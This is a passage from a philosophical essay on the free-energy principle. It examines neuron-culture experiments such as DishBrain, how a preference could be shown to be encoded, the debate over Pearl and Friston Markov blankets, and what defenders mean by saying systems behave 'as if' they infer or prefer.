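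Isomura and colleagues also gave some cultures drugs that alter inhibition. Bicuculline, which blocks it, raised the average response from 3.0 to 3.7 spikes per pulse pattern in six experiments. Diazepam, which enhances it, lowered the average response to 2.3 in seven experiments. Both drugs made the cultures worse at separating the sources. The model also learned badly when the researchers changed its prior for each source from the correct value of 0.5 to 0.8 or 0.2.

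This agreement is weaker evidence for an encoded prior than it seems. The researchers estimate a culture's prior from its average firing, so a drug that increases firing will tend to increase the estimated prior whether or not the culture has beliefs. Learning also got worse whether firing was increased or decreased. That result doesn't depend on the estimate, but we might expect a network that fires too much or too little to learn badly on almost any theory.

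Isomura and colleagues acknowledge that the free-energy principle can arguably describe any data and that mapping neurons to a Bayesian model is therefore not enough, so they made forecasts. But the forecasts come from the equations of an ordinary neural network, and a physiologist who left out the Bayesian labels would have predicted the same responses. The experiment can support this network model over networks that learn differently, but not show that the firing is a belief rather than something that obeys the same equation. Even for the comparison between networks, Isomura and colleagues don't fit any of the alternatives in the main text.

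The experiment is about perception. The cultures could not influence the pulses, so they had nothing to pursue or avoid. Even if we accept the whole interpretation, and say that a culture on bicuculline expected the sources to be on, we have no reason to say that it wanted them to be on.

### A culture that controls a paddle

We can look for preferences only in a culture whose activity has consequences. *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* (Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues, 2022) describes DishBrain, a system that connected mouse or human cortical neurons to a simulated game of Pong. Pulses at eight electrodes indicated where the ball was and became more frequent as it approached. The paddle moved up or down depending on which of two regions of the culture was more active.

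The researchers reasoned that if neurons act to minimise free energy, they should avoid activity that leads to unpredictable input. They therefore gave the culture a brief, regular burst of pulses when the paddle hit the ball. When the paddle missed, they gave the culture four seconds of pulses at random places and times, and after a pause the ball set off in a random direction.

On average, rallies were longer in the next fifteen minutes of play than in the first five, across 101 sessions with mouse neurons (t = 6.15) and 138 sessions with human neurons (t = 10.44). If these tests paired the two periods of each session, the average improvements were about 0.6 and 0.9 standard deviations. There was no such improvement in dishes without cells, in cultures that received no information about the ball, in simulations where random noise moved the paddle, or with kidney cells, which are not electrically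 active.

The cultures' behaviour changed, but the size of the change is easy to overstate. The 239 sessions came from only 20 cultures, so they were not fully independent. The human cultures began worse than the cell-free dishes and the noise-driven paddle, so part of their improvement was recovery from a poor start, though they ended ahead of every control group. On rallies of more than three hits, they finished ahead of only the noise-driven paddle. The researchers did not randomise the experiments and did not find robust learning from one day to the next.

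### Was it unpredictability that the cultures avoided?

A second set of 486 sessions varied the feedback.

| Condition | After a hit | After a miss | Change in rally length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stimulus | Regular pulses on all eight electrodes (75 mV, 100 Hz, 0.1 seconds) | Random pulses (150 mV, 5 Hz, 4 seconds), then a random restart | Significant increase (t = 7.48) |
| Silent | No special pulses | Silence for the same time, then a random restart | No significant increase |
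| No feedback | No special pulses | The ball bounces and play continues | No significant increase |

In the last fifteen minutes, the silent condition still produced longer rallies than no feedback. This is good evidence that the consequences of the cultures' activity mattered, because information about the ball was not enough on its own. But the pulses after a miss differed from those after a hit in voltage, frequency and duration as well as predictability, and the cultures might have been responding to any of these. Kagan and colleagues note that the higher voltage could force neurons to fire and so would be more disruptive.

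They also suggest a mechanism that involves no avoidance. Regular pulses might stabilise the connections that had just produced a hit, while random pulses might disrupt those that had produced a miss, so successful patterns would survive. The researchers regard this as a possible mechanism behind the free-energy account, but it could operate in a culture that doesn't represent predictability, or anything else, as a goal.

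One measurement does not fit the free-energy account well. Kagan and colleagues used the entropy of the neurons' firing, a measure of its unpredictability, as a proxy for average surprise. As they had predicted, entropy rose after the random pulses, but it rose even more after silence, which produced less learning. They argue that the entropy of a culture's activity need not match that of its input, and that the random restart made even the silent condition less predictable than successful play. They also say that minimising entropy may be too simple an account, and that the results "are not conclusive".

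Researchers could run a more direct test by giving two groups of cultures the same number of 150 mV pulses after each miss, over the same four seconds, in a fixed pattern for one group and a random pattern for the other. If unpredictability drives the learning, the group with the random pattern should learn more. Researchers could also swap the consequences, so that hits lead to random pulses and misses to regular ones, and see whether the paddle starts to avoid the ball. Neither test is among the reported conditions. *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures* compares how much experience DishBrain cultures and deep reinforcement learning algorithms need to learn, which doesn't show what the cultures are learning to avoid.

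It is also unclear which preference we should attribute to the cultures. The researchers wanted the paddle to hit the ball, and they describe the behaviour as "externally defined", but the cultures received only pulses. A preference for regular pulses, an aversion to strong ones or an aversion to four-second interruptions would have produced longer rallies.

### The dispute about sentience

The word "sentience" in the title drew more criticism than the choice of controls. Kagan and colleagues had defined it as being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes. The neuroscientist Tara Spires-Jones called the results "simple (albeit interesting and scientifically important) circuit responses" in comments published by the Science Media Centre (2022). Thirty scientists signed a critical letter, *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish*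 (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023), which described a widespread negative reaction among researchers.

Kagan, Razi and colleagues (2023), in *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience*, reject the charges that they oversold their results and used unsupported terms. They say they meant "sentience" in a deflationary sense, like "surprise" and "belief" in the free-energy literature, and propose that future articles include glossaries. A glossary would prevent some misunderstandings, but it would also make clear that if a sentient system is one that responds adaptively to input, showing that a culture is sentient does not show that it wants anything. Milford, Shaw and Starke (2023), in *Playing Brains*, take the theory behind the experiment more seriously and argue that, on the creators' own neuroscientific assumptions, DishBrain's design may risk creating artificial suffering.

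### How to find a preference

To show that a preference is encoded, researchers would need to find a state inside the system that they can alter separately from its beliefs. Altering this state should change what the system pursues without changing what it expects.

Suppose we silence a group of neurons in each of the two lizards at the boulder, and both lose their eastern bias. We would know where the bias came from, but not whether it was a belief or a preference. If the first lizard gave an eastern sun a probability of 0.7 and now gives it 0.5, its surprise at a western sun has fallen from 1.204 nats to 0.693. If the second lizard always thought the two faces equally likely to be sunny, its surprise was 0.693 nats both before and after. So if we already had a neural response that reliably tracked how unexpected an event was, we could see which lizard's expectations had changed. In the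 lizard whose expectations stayed the same, the silenced neurons are a good candidate for part of a preference.

We would still have to rule out changes in precision and habit. A drop in precision would make the lizard less consistent about food as well as warmth, and swapping the warm and cold places would again reveal a habit. The researchers should also predict the size of the effect in a new task. At a precision of 2, for example, halving a log-preference gap of 1 should lower the probability of choosing the warmer place from 0.881 to 0.731. *Inferential planning in the frontal cortex*, a simulation study, separates the value of an outcome from the value of information, so experimenters have two quantities to look for.

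Some active inference models could never pass this test. In the handwriting simulation, a single expectation was both the forecast and the target, so nobody could change one without changing the other. The canonical networks come closer to passing. Reversing the modulator's rule in the maze would eventually lead the agent to go left, without directly changing its beliefs about the walls. But the modulator acts only by changing synapses, so a trained agent would at first keep going right out of habit, like the lizard that returns to the cooled rock.

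In DishBrain, activity in the sensory region correlated more strongly with activity in the motor regions during play than at rest. This suggests that the culture was using its input. But the researchers did not identify a state that represented predictable input as a goal, or alter such a state to see whether the paddle's behaviour changed.

A thermostat would easily pass the test. Turning its dial changes the temperature it maintains, but doesn't change its measurement of the room until the heating responds. If having a preference in the literal sense requires only a setting that can be changed separately in this way, then a thermostat literally has a preference. Anyone who rejects that conclusion needs a further condition, which recordings alone will not provide.

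## Is a Markov blanket a boundary in the world or a feature of a model?

Even if the setting of a thermostat's dial is a preference, we still have to say whether it belongs to the thermostat, the whole heating system, or the household that set the dial. Many researchers who use the free-energy principle would answer by looking for a Markov blanket, because they attribute beliefs and preferences to whatever a blanket encloses.

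Where we draw the blanket also affects what the preference is about. If we draw it at a lizard's skin, the lizard's temperature is a state of the lizard, which basks to keep itself in the state it prefers. If we draw it around the brain, the rest of the body is part of the outside world, and the brain prefers a certain pattern of signals from the nerves. If we draw it around the lizard and its boulder together, the heat that passes from rock to belly never crosses the boundary. The animal behaves identically in all three cases. So if the modeller chooses the blanket, they also choose which system has the preference.

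Bruineberg and colleagues argue that the free-energy literature confuses two things called "Markov blankets". They name them Pearl blankets and Friston blankets, the former after Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who introduced the idea in 1988.

### Pearl's blankets

Pearl's Markov blankets belong to Bayesian networks, which are diagrams where an arrow runs from one variable to another if the second depends directly on the first. In a standard example, a burglar or a cat can cause movement in a house, and either movement or a power surge can set off the alarm. Two neighbours, Gloria and John, may phone the owner when they hear the alarm, though John has tinnitus and sometimes phones when it hasn't sounded.

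A variable's blanket consists of its parents (the variables with arrows into it), its children (the variables it has arrows to) and its children's other parents. *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026), a survey, still defines it this way. The blanket of John's phone call is the alarm and the tinnitus. Once we know both, hearing that Gloria phoned does not help us predict whether John will. The blanket of movement is the burglar, the cat, the alarm and the power surge. The surge belongs because, if the alarm rang, learning that there was a surge would be enough to explain it and would make movement less likely.

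Statisticians use Markov blankets to reduce computation. Bruineberg and colleagues describe a network with 18 hidden variables, in which updating the estimate of one variable means averaging over the six in its blanket instead of all 17 others.

In a diagram where a house alarm influences whether John calls, the Markov blanket of his call is a feature of the diagram, not a physical part of the house. If we add the battery in John's phone as another influence on his call, the call's blanket gains a member, although nothing about John or the alarm has changed.

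### From a diagram to a membrane

The newer use goes back to a simulation of a "primordial soup" that Friston published in 2013. Particles moved through a thick fluid and exerted short-range mechanical and electrochemical forces on one another, though a third of them could not influence the others electrochemically. Once the particles had formed a blob, Friston recorded which ones influenced which and treated the record as a Bayesian network. He classified the eight most densely connected particles as internal states, their parents, children and children's other parents as the blanket, and everything else as external. Within the blanket, particles with external parents counted as sensory states and the rest as active states.

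In a picture of the result, the blanket particles surround the internal ones like a cell membrane. Bruineberg and colleagues do not find this surprising, since the forces act only at short range and the particles lie close together. They also point out that the picture depends on many choices. The method counted electrochemical influences but ignored mechanical ones, and it needed a threshold for treating two particles as connected. The choice of eight internal particles seems to have been largely arbitrary, and with a higher number some of the apparent membrane would have counted as internal.

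Bruineberg and colleagues object most to the next step, in which writers treat the blanket as part of a real cell or animal. Allen and Friston, for example, wrote in 2018 that a system's existence "depends upon conserving its boundary, known technically as a Markov blanket". Bruineberg and colleagues compare this to mistaking the contour lines on a map for features of the landscape. (Kiverstein and Kirchhoff, who defend the realist reading, reply that the criticism commits a "literalist fallacy".)

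### The doctor's hammer

To show what can go wrong, Bruineberg and colleagues draw a small network for the knee-jerk reflex. A doctor's intention leads to a hammer tap, and a patient's intention leads to a motor command from the brain. Either the tap or the command can activate neurons in the spinal cord, which make the leg move. Someone could also move the leg by kicking it.

We can look for a blanket in this network only after choosing which variable is internal, and what we find depends on that choice.

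| Internal variable | Blanket | Outside |
|---|---|---|
| Motor command | Patient's intention, hammer, spinal neurons | Doctor's intention, leg movement, other person's kick |
| Spinal neurons | Hammer, motor command, leg movement, other person's kick | Doctor's intention, patient's intention |

In the first row, the hammer belongs to the blanket because it is the other parent of the spinal neurons' activity. Suppose that in a given second the brain sends a command with probability 0.1, the hammer strikes with probability 0.1, and the neurons fire if either happens. If the neurons fire, the probability that there was a command is 0.1/0.19, or 0.53. It falls back to 0.1 if we then learn that the hammer struck, and rises to 1 if we learn that it did not. So learning whether the hammer struck can change the probability of a command even when we already know what the neurons did.

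This is statistically correct, but it is an absurd account of where the patient ends, because it makes the doctor's hammer one of the patient's sensory states. Choosing the spinal neurons instead makes the other person's kick one of the patient's active states. It also puts the patient's intention outside the blanket, along with the doctor's, so if we used this blanket to assign preferences, the patient's wish to move the leg would belong to the patient's environment.

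Rainer Spiegel (2022), a physician, objects in *Good theoretical debate, but insufficient proof of concept* that the network is not a knee-jerk reflex. The real reflex passes through a single synapse in the spinal cord and involves neither the patient's intention nor commands from the brain. Removing those variables and the other person's kick leaves a chain from the doctor's intention to the hammer, the spinal neurons and the movement. Spiegel thinks the odd boundaries then disappear, though they would return if the model included other influences on the reflex, such as hormonal disorders. But the hammer is a sensory state in Spiegel's chain too, so correcting the physiology does not remove it from the blanket.

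Bruineberg and colleagues themselves raise a better objection, that the network is too coarse. The hammer stretches a tendon and a muscle, and a sensory nerve carries the signal to the spinal cord. If we add the nerve to the network, it replaces the hammer as the other parent of the spinal neurons' activity, and the hammer moves outside the blanket. But we can keep adding detail. The blanket now runs through a nerve inside the leg, and a still finer model would move it to the chemicals at the last synapse. A doctor would put the boundary at the skin, but only because doctors already know what a patient is.

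### Inference with a model and inference within a model

Bruineberg and colleagues use these difficulties to separate two research programmes. In "inference with a model", someone uses a model to infer something hidden. A scientist might use brain recordings and eye movements to find out which generative model best explains how people look around a scene. Those people may also be using a model of the scene. Blankets can simplify the calculations in either model, but they don't mark where a person's body ends.

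In "inference within a model", the scientist represents the whole world, or a simulated soup, as a network. A blanket then divides the network into an agent and an environment, and the agent's internal states carry out inference about the environment. The blanket is now meant to show which part of the world is the agent.

Either answer makes it hard to draw philosophical conclusions from blankets. If a blanket is only a statistical tool, we cannot use it to establish where an agent ends. If it is a boundary in the world, we need further premises about how the variables in a network correspond to physical things, and our conclusions may come from those premises rather than from the blanket. We usually choose the simplest network that predicts the data well, but which network that is depends on what data we collected and what we wanted to predict. If we have a better reason to prefer one network,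 we may already know where the agent is and not need the blanket to find it.

Bruineberg and colleagues argue that counting only the blankets around systems that minimise free energy would exclude too little, since researchers have described the Watt governor, the Earth's climate and networks of enzymes as doing so.

The two programmes roughly match the two sources of preferences. When psychiatrists fit a preference distribution to a patient's choices, they are doing inference with a model, and they already know the preference is the patient's. The dilemma affects the other source, the derivation from physics, which starts with a set of interacting states and is meant to be used to identify which of them make up a thing that has preferences.

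### One boundary or many

In his commentary *Maps and territories, smoke, and mirrors* (2022), Friston accepts that no blanket is privileged. There are blankets within blankets, and many ways to divide up the states at any one scale. But he denies that this makes the divisions arbitrary.

The pebble example illustrates both points. Temperatures form a chain from the air through the outer and inner layers to the core. We can take the core as the inside and the inner layer as its blanket, which leaves the pebble's surface outside, or we can take the core and inner layer as the inside and the outer layer as the blanket. If we always use the smallest possible blanket and leave something outside it, there are six ways to divide the four parts. In one of these the inside is the air, and in another it is the air and the outer layer. But not every division works. The inner layer cannot separate an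 inside made up of the core and outer layer from the air, because the outer layer touches the air directly.

Mark Sprevak (2022), in *What realism about agents requires*, argues that realists should have expected many boundaries. Cells, brain regions, people and nations can all count as agents, and some of them contain others. We have to say what kind of agent we mean before asking where it ends, and that choice determines which variables and which kinds of stability matter. Sprevak compares a blanket to someone's average coffee consumption. An average is a property of numbers, and we have to decide how to measure the coffee, but that the person averages three cups a day is still a fact about them.

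I think Bruineberg and colleagues' example of contour lines supports Sprevak's case more than their own. A cartographer chooses to draw a line at 500 metres, but the shape of the hill determines where the line goes. A Markov blanket can likewise depend on a modeller's choices and still give us true information about the world.

Sprevak's realism gives us too many bearers of preferences. If the lizard, its brain and the lizard with its boulder all have blankets, we can describe each of them as having preferences. To single out the lizard, we have to say first that we are interested in animals, because having a blanket doesn't distinguish it from the other two.

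Marco Facchin (2022), in *There is no "inference within a model"*, concludes that using statistical blankets to discover real systems is circular, because a blanket is always the blanket of some target variable, which we must identify first. Starting from a single internal variable rather than the whole system doesn't avoid the circularity. The blanket of a single neuron consists of whatever directly affects it, whatever it directly affects, and the other influences on those effects. To get a blanket at the skin, we have to begin by treating everything beneath the skin as internal.

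Facchin also doubts that blankets can settle whether a mind extends beyond the body. Suppose someone with a failing memory keeps their long-term plans in a notebook, and we ask whether the notebook is part of what makes those plans theirs. If "internal" just means "inside the blanket", and the blanket encloses everything that makes up the plans, then the plans are internal wherever the notebook is. The definition alone would settle the dispute, and we would learn nothing about notebooks or minds.

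Wanja Wiese (2022), in *Does the metaphysical dog wag its formal tail?*, defends the free-energy principle by pointing out that other theories of mind also take the boundary between a system and its surroundings for granted. Functionalists, for example, define mental states by what those states do, but don't derive the boundary from neutral premises. This fairly defends using the principle to study a system we have already picked out, but it means giving up hope of using the principle to identify the system in the first place.

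### How seriously to take a blanket

*A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (Seth, Korbak and Tschantz, 2022) accepts the distinction between Pearl and Friston blankets but treats them as the ends of a continuum. A modeller can start with a blanket as a convenient tool and gradually add features of the real boundary, such as the processes by which a cell rebuilds its membrane. The more specific the model is about mechanisms, the more reasonable a realist interpretation becomes.

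They apply the same idea to the difference between being a model and having one. To an observer, the Watt governor is a model of its engine, whereas a brain that predicts its sensory input and corrects the errors is better described as having a model. Seth and colleagues suggest that we are justified in saying a system has a model if this leads to testable predictions we would not otherwise have made.

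This test is useful, and one could also apply it to preferences, but it makes the blanket less important. If we measure how a cell repairs its membrane and add this to the model, our evidence for a real boundary comes from the measurements. We would have the same evidence without calculating whether the inside and outside were statistically independent.

In *The Emperor Is Naked*, their response to the 35 commentaries, Bruineberg and colleagues welcome the idea of a spectrum but reject where Seth and colleagues place the two blankets on it. A realist can use Pearl blankets to look for real features of the world, and someone who thinks all scientific theories are merely tools can use Friston blankets. What a blanket is meant to represent is a separate issue from how literally to take the representation.

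The target article described the instrumental reading as safe but uninteresting. According to the response, the philosopher Matteo Colombo doubts that it is as successful or as uninteresting as the article suggests, and warns that it could detach the framework from empirical validation. He has a point, since the claim that a blanket is useful might be false if another way of dividing the same data predicts better. The instrumental reading also has an awkward consequence for preferences. If one modeller attributes a preference for warmth to the lizard and another attributes a preference for certain nerve signals to its brain, they are not disagreeing, because they have only chosen different tools.

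A blanket might also be a feature of the animal's own model. In *Causal surgery under a Markov blanket*, Daniel Yon and Philip Corlett (2022) suggest that people and other animals may represent which parts of the world depend on their actions. This is testable, because an animal with such a representation should experiment more when it is unsure what it controls. Yon and Corlett speculate that a disordered representation of this kind might explain why some people with psychosis claim to control outside events or deny having controlled their own movements. But an animal could be wrong about what it controls, so its representation would not settle where the animal ends either.

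### Can an algorithm find the blanket?

Well-established algorithms can find Pearl blankets, but the modeller still has to choose the variable whose blanket they look for. *High-Order Markov Blanket Discovery via a k-Order Relaxation of the Faithfulness Assumption* (2026) presents an algorithm that builds up a set of candidate variables and then removes the unnecessary ones. Under certain conditions, the result is provably the correct blanket. The algorithm takes the target variable as an input, as Facchin's argument would lead us to expect.

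Jeff Beck and Maxwell Ramstead go further in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025), with an algorithm that starts from measurements of many small elements, such as the positions of particles over time. It assumes that a few hidden variables drive all the elements, and that these variables fall into an external group, a blanket group and an internal group. The external and internal groups can influence each other only through the blanket. The algorithm then looks for the assignment of elements to groups that best explains the measurements. An element can change groups over time, so the method can follow a boundary that moves or exchanges material with its surroundings, but no element can pass directly from the internal group to the external group.

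This improves on the primordial soup because nobody has to name eight internal particles in advance. But Beck and Ramstead presume that the hidden variables have a blanket structure, so the algorithm looks for the best blanket without first establishing that there is one. The modeller also still decides what to measure, and recording only temperatures might give a different boundary around the lizard than recording movements or chemical concentrations.

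*Design, Cups, and Blankets* (2026), which builds on the algorithm for product design, describes another limit. The algorithm finds whichever blanket the data support most strongly, with no guidance about what it should mean or do. In the design example, the blanket is the surface of a cup. The rule against direct influence applies equally in both directions, so it gives no reason to call the cup the agent and its surroundings the environment, or to attribute a preference to either.

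A third approach is to propose a blanket and test it. *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray–Scott Spots?* (2026) does this for a simulated chemical reaction in which two substances form spots that grow and divide. The proposed blanket is the net flow of the two substances across a spot's edge. The paper tests whether this flow changes slowly compared with the states on either side, whether sensory and active influences run in different directions, and, most importantly, whether the inside and outside become independent once the flow is known. The test for independence uses conditional mutual information, which is zero only if the inside and outside are independent given the flow, and which can detect relationships that a correlation would miss.

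These tests give Sprevak's kind of realism some content, because a proposed blanket can fail them. But they still leave the modeller a choice. The researchers chose the flow as the blanket and acknowledge that the mathematical guarantee they rely on does not cover that choice.

### Preferences without blankets

An animal's memory creates a further problem for drawing the blanket at its senses. Suppose a lizard remembers that a boulder now out of sight was warm yesterday. Its brain carries information about the boulder that its present sensory and active states do not. But if those states form a blanket in the steady-state sense, its internal states can't carry more information about the outside than the blanket does. Bruineberg and colleagues credit this point to a commentary by Virgo, Rosas and Biehl, and note that defenders have allowed for memory by temporarily dropping the steady-state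 assumption. The path version of a blanket, which includes its history, also avoids the problem, because that history includes the lizard's skin sensing the boulder's warmth yesterday.

Many active inference models depend heavily on past information, and Bruineberg and colleagues observe that these models do not need Friston blankets. In the FrozenLake game, for example, the programmer decides what the agent can observe and which moves it can make, so it is clear from the start which part of the program has the preference distribution. An experimenter who models a person's choices also knows from the start who the person is. It is unclear what has the preference only when someone tries to work it out from the physics, and for the pebble there are six candidates.

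## What do the principle's defenders mean by "as if"?

Even if the preference belongs to the whole animal, we still have to say what we are attributing to it. The principle's defenders often say only that a system behaves "as if" it had beliefs or preferences. Friston points out that the foundational papers are full of such phrases. The qualification can mean at least three different things.

### Equivalence, idealisation and fiction

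Suppose a bacterium swims in straight runs and occasionally tumbles, which points it in a random new direction. It tumbles with a probability of 0.1 per second while the sugar concentration around it is rising, and 0.3 otherwise, so on average it drifts towards sugar.

"As if it preferred sugar" might express a mathematical equivalence. A modeller can build an active inference agent that scores running above tumbling by 2.197 nats when sugar is rising and by 0.847 nats when it isn't. At a precision of 1, the agent tumbles exactly as often as the bacterium. In this sense, "the bacterium prefers sugar" only restates the two tumbling rates in different terms.

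The phrase might instead mark an idealisation, which is a stronger claim. On this reading, something in the bacterium, presumably its receptors and the reactions that link them to its flagella, works roughly as the model describes, although the modeller has left out much, such as how the receptors behave when sugar is plentiful. The sentence is approximately true, and more detail would make it more accurate.

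Or the preference might be a useful fiction that helps predict where bacteria will gather but need not correspond to anything inside them. *Is the free-energy principle a formal theory of semantics?* discusses the same view of neural representations and combines it with the view that their contents are purely mathematical.

The meanings have different consequences when the description fails. Suppose the bacterium swims just as readily towards a chemical that fits the same receptor but has no food value. If we meant an equivalence, we mistranslated and must redo the calculation. If we meant an idealisation, we have learned that the bacterium prefers an active receptor, which sugar usually brings about. If we meant a fiction, we can keep using it wherever sugar is the only chemical present that fits the receptor.

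Defenders don't always keep to one meaning. Kirchhoff and colleagues object that the article on semantics incoherently presents its position as both instrumentalist and a "nuanced realism". In *Sentience and the Origins of Consciousness*, Friston, Wiese and Hobson (2020) use "as if" differently, for systems that *only* behave as if they computed with probabilistic beliefs. They contrast these with systems we understand better by describing them as computing, and with systems whose internal states also represent something. They leave open where computing begins, because settling that would require a theory of computation. The equivalence can hold for all of these systems, so we can't use it to determine which kind the bacterium is.

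### The Moon and the rolling ball

Michael Kirchhoff, a philosopher at the University of Wollongong, argues in his book *The Idealized Mind* (2025) that we can explain the brain by generative models and probabilistic inference only by idealising it. In a commentary on the book, Friston asks whether the free-energy account of the brain contains any "spherical cows", and answers "yes and no". The term comes from a joke about a physicist who solves a dairy farm's problems, but only for spherical cows in a vacuum.

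Friston's example is the Moon, which an astronomer can treat as a sphere with only a position and a velocity, although anyone who wants to land there needs to know about the craters. He says that the sphere involves no approximation at the astronomer's scale. He appeals to the renormalisation group, a set of techniques in physics for averaging out fine detail and recovering the same kind of law at a larger scale. Likewise, he argues, the activity of whole populations of neurons is exactly inference under a generative model when described at a suitable scale.

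Kirchhoff, in *Response to Karl Friston*, accepts this but adds that the description of the Moon is exact only if we put the Moon in a theoretical vacuum. He compares the free-energy principle to Galileo's law of equal heights, which says that a ball released at the top of one side of a U-shaped track will climb to the same height on the other side, whatever the track's exact shape. A real ball stops short because of friction and air resistance. Kirchhoff thinks the principle, like Galileo's law, is valid in an idealised model, and he does not mean this as a criticism.

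Kirchhoff is right about the Moon. Tides widen its orbit by nearly 4 centimetres a year, which they could not do if the Earth and the Moon were perfectly rigid spheres. Friston's general point survives, because some coarse descriptions are exact. In Newtonian mechanics, the acceleration of the Moon's centre of mass is exactly the total force on the Moon divided by its mass, however irregular its surface. Whether inference is an exact description of a brain depends on whether the brain meets the derivation's conditions. The pebble met them, but it consisted only of four temperatures and a set of equations, and real pebbles and brains are more complicated.

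Friston also suggests that the brain itself may do some of the simplifying. The evidence for a generative model rises with its accuracy and falls with its complexity, so a brain that maximises evidence should favour simple models. It might then look as if it were making the same approximations as a physicist. Some of the theory's idealisations could therefore be correct descriptions of the brain, but someone would have to show that the brain simplifies in the same places as the theory.

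### What an exact equivalence leaves open

Even if the equivalence were exact, it would not show that the bacterium prefers sugar. We can construct a counterpart to the incompetent lizard that wanted to be cold by reversing the sign of every score in the bacterium's model and setting its precision to −1. The resulting agent prefers to avoid sugar but tumbles with the same probabilities as before. Both models are exactly equivalent to the tumbling rates, but they attribute opposite preferences to the bacterium, so they cannot both be literally true.

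A defender could reply that "preference" is only the name of a term in the model, so the two models don't conflict. But then "the bacterium prefers sugar" describes only how often it tumbles. If "prefers" is meant to imply anything more, the equivalence of the two models is no evidence for it.

A reader's comment on Kirchhoff's response makes a more sweeping objection. The reader argues that Galileo, in ignoring friction, only left out one physical property, whereas describing neurons as inferring adds meaning, which is not a physical property and which no amount of averaging over neurons could produce. The reader concludes that neurons don't infer. Averaging is indeed not enough, but the conclusion goes too far, since a pocket calculator does arithmetic and also consists entirely of physical parts. We need a further account of what makes a physical process count as arithmetic or inference.

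### Whose model is it?

Van Es (2021) argues in *Tools for Thought* that the free-energy literature conflates the models scientists make of organisms with the models organisms supposedly use. Meteorologists use models to predict the weather, but this doesn't mean that the weather uses a model.

Van Es finds the slip in a passage Friston published in 2013. The passage starts from the fact that organisms keep their states within certain limits. A modeller can represent this as low average surprise. Low surprise is mathematically the same as high evidence for a model, and maximising that evidence is a form of approximate Bayesian inference. The passage then concludes that organisms infer the state of the world from their sensations. But each earlier step replaces one mathematical description with another, so the steps show only that we can describe the organism in any of these ways. The conclusion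 presents one of those descriptions as the mechanism behind the behaviour.

Van Es also argues that if the models are read literally, too many things count as modellers. Researchers have described an organism's environment as modelling the organism, but the environment is a changing collection of trees, animals and air, and it is hard to see what in it could make the inferences. Where an organism's internal states track the outside world, they merely covary with it, as a tree's rings covary with its age. The tree does not use its rings to estimate its age, though a scientist can.

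Van Es is an instrumentalist only about the models, and a realist about the statistical relations they describe between organisms and their surroundings. On this view, the link between rising sugar and less frequent tumbling is real, but the preference is part of the scientist's description of that link.

Andrews (2021), in *The math is not the territory*, reaches a similar position by distinguishing a model's structure from its construal, which is what a scientist takes the structure to be about. In 1910 Alfred Lotka published equations for chemical concentrations that oscillate as a reaction settles down. In 1926 Vito Volterra used equivalent equations to explain why predatory fish had flourished in the Adriatic when fishing nearly stopped during the First World War. Only the construal makes the equations about chemicals or fish. Andrews argues that the free-energy principle is likewise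 an empty structure, and that only the models people build with it can be true or false.

The word "preference" may have stayed attached to the equations after losing its original meaning, as "free energy" did. In Richard Feynman's work on statistical physics, free energy was a physical quantity. In the 1990s, machine learning researchers adapted a method from that work and kept the name for a purely statistical quantity. Andrews remarks that a system prefers its most probable states in the way that a cat likes a laptop or "a ball likes to roll downhill". Most of us would say that the cat really likes the laptop and that the ball doesn't like anything, but the equations can describe both as moving towards more probable states.

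Andrews accepts instrumentalism about the mathematics, and thinks that most of the literature already assumes it, but rejects part of van Es's argument for it. Van Es claims that organisms cannot have models, because scientific models represent their targets or depend on the social practice of science. Andrews replies that a generative model is just a joint probability distribution, which does not have to meet philosophers' standards for scientific models. Many philosophers also deny that scientific models have to represent anything. These are good replies, but they do not affect van Es's analysis of the 2013 passage, because an equivalence between two descriptions is not a mechanism, whatever we mean by "model".

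### The literalist fallacy

Kirchhoff and colleagues accuse instrumentalists of a "literalist fallacy", which is to argue that realism about free-energy models is false because realism requires literal truth and the models distort their targets. Realists have never required a whole model to be literally true. Galileo's models combined real projectiles with frictionless planes, which don't exist. Sadi Carnot described a perfectly reversible heat engine that could never be built, yet it gives the maximum efficiency of real engines. A free-energy model might similarly combine real neurons and reflex arcs with an abstract quantity, variational free energy, that organisms do not literally minimise.

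They treat approximation separately from idealisation. Following Hohwy, they suggest that a brain can literally perform approximate inference without calculating any probabilities, as long as its states come close to those it would have if it performed exact inference. But the pebble meets this criterion at least as well as any brain, because the average temperature of its core exactly matches the correct estimate of the air's temperature.

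Robertson, Kiverstein and Kirchhoff say that they are not defending realism about every free-energy model. Their test case is research on eye movements, where they take the success of active inference models as initial evidence that the models describe something real. In one experiment, people searched a simple display for dots while researchers recorded their brain activity and eye movements. The coupling between two attention networks changed in strength during the search, which fits the idea that these connections encode beliefs about what one would see by looking in a given place. If they do, the result is evidence about the part of the model that represents beliefs, but the model could still be wrong about what the person wanted.

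Kirchhoff and colleagues are right that a distorted model can still be partly true, so instrumentalism does not follow from distortion. But this does not establish realism about preferences, because a model can mix real things with convenient inventions, and we have to ask which of the two each term describes. The term "prior preference" might describe something real, like Galileo's projectile, or a convenient invention, like the frictionless plane.

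The two sides also disagree less than their labels suggest. Van Es says that generative models capture real statistical relations, and Kirchhoff and colleagues answer that this is just the kind of similarity between model and organism that a realist needs. If so, both sides can agree on everything the bacterium does and on how its swimming depends on sugar. They still dispute whether those facts are enough to call its preference real.

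### A map of something that behaves like a map

Critics often say that the free-energy literature confuses the map with the territory. In *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy*, Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston (2022) reply that this accusation is itself a fallacy. They describe the principle as a theory of inferences about inferences, in which a scientist models a system that can itself be treated as modelling its surroundings. *A framework for the use of generative modelling in non-equilibrium statistical mechanics* (2024) restates the argument, describing the theory as a map of a part of the territory that looks to an external observer "as if" it were a map.

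This answers the charge that the theory is confused, since a historian can draw a plan of a map room without mistaking the plan for the maps on the shelves. The comparison is weaker, though, because Ramstead and colleagues do not assume that the system literally makes inferences. Suppose a geologist sketches cracks in a rock face that happen to match the streets of a nearby town. The sketch is a map of something that looks as if it were a map, and a visitor could use it to find the station. But the cracks aren't the rock's map of the town, because the rock does nothing with them. To show that a bacterium has a map, or a preference, one would have to say what the bacterium does with it.

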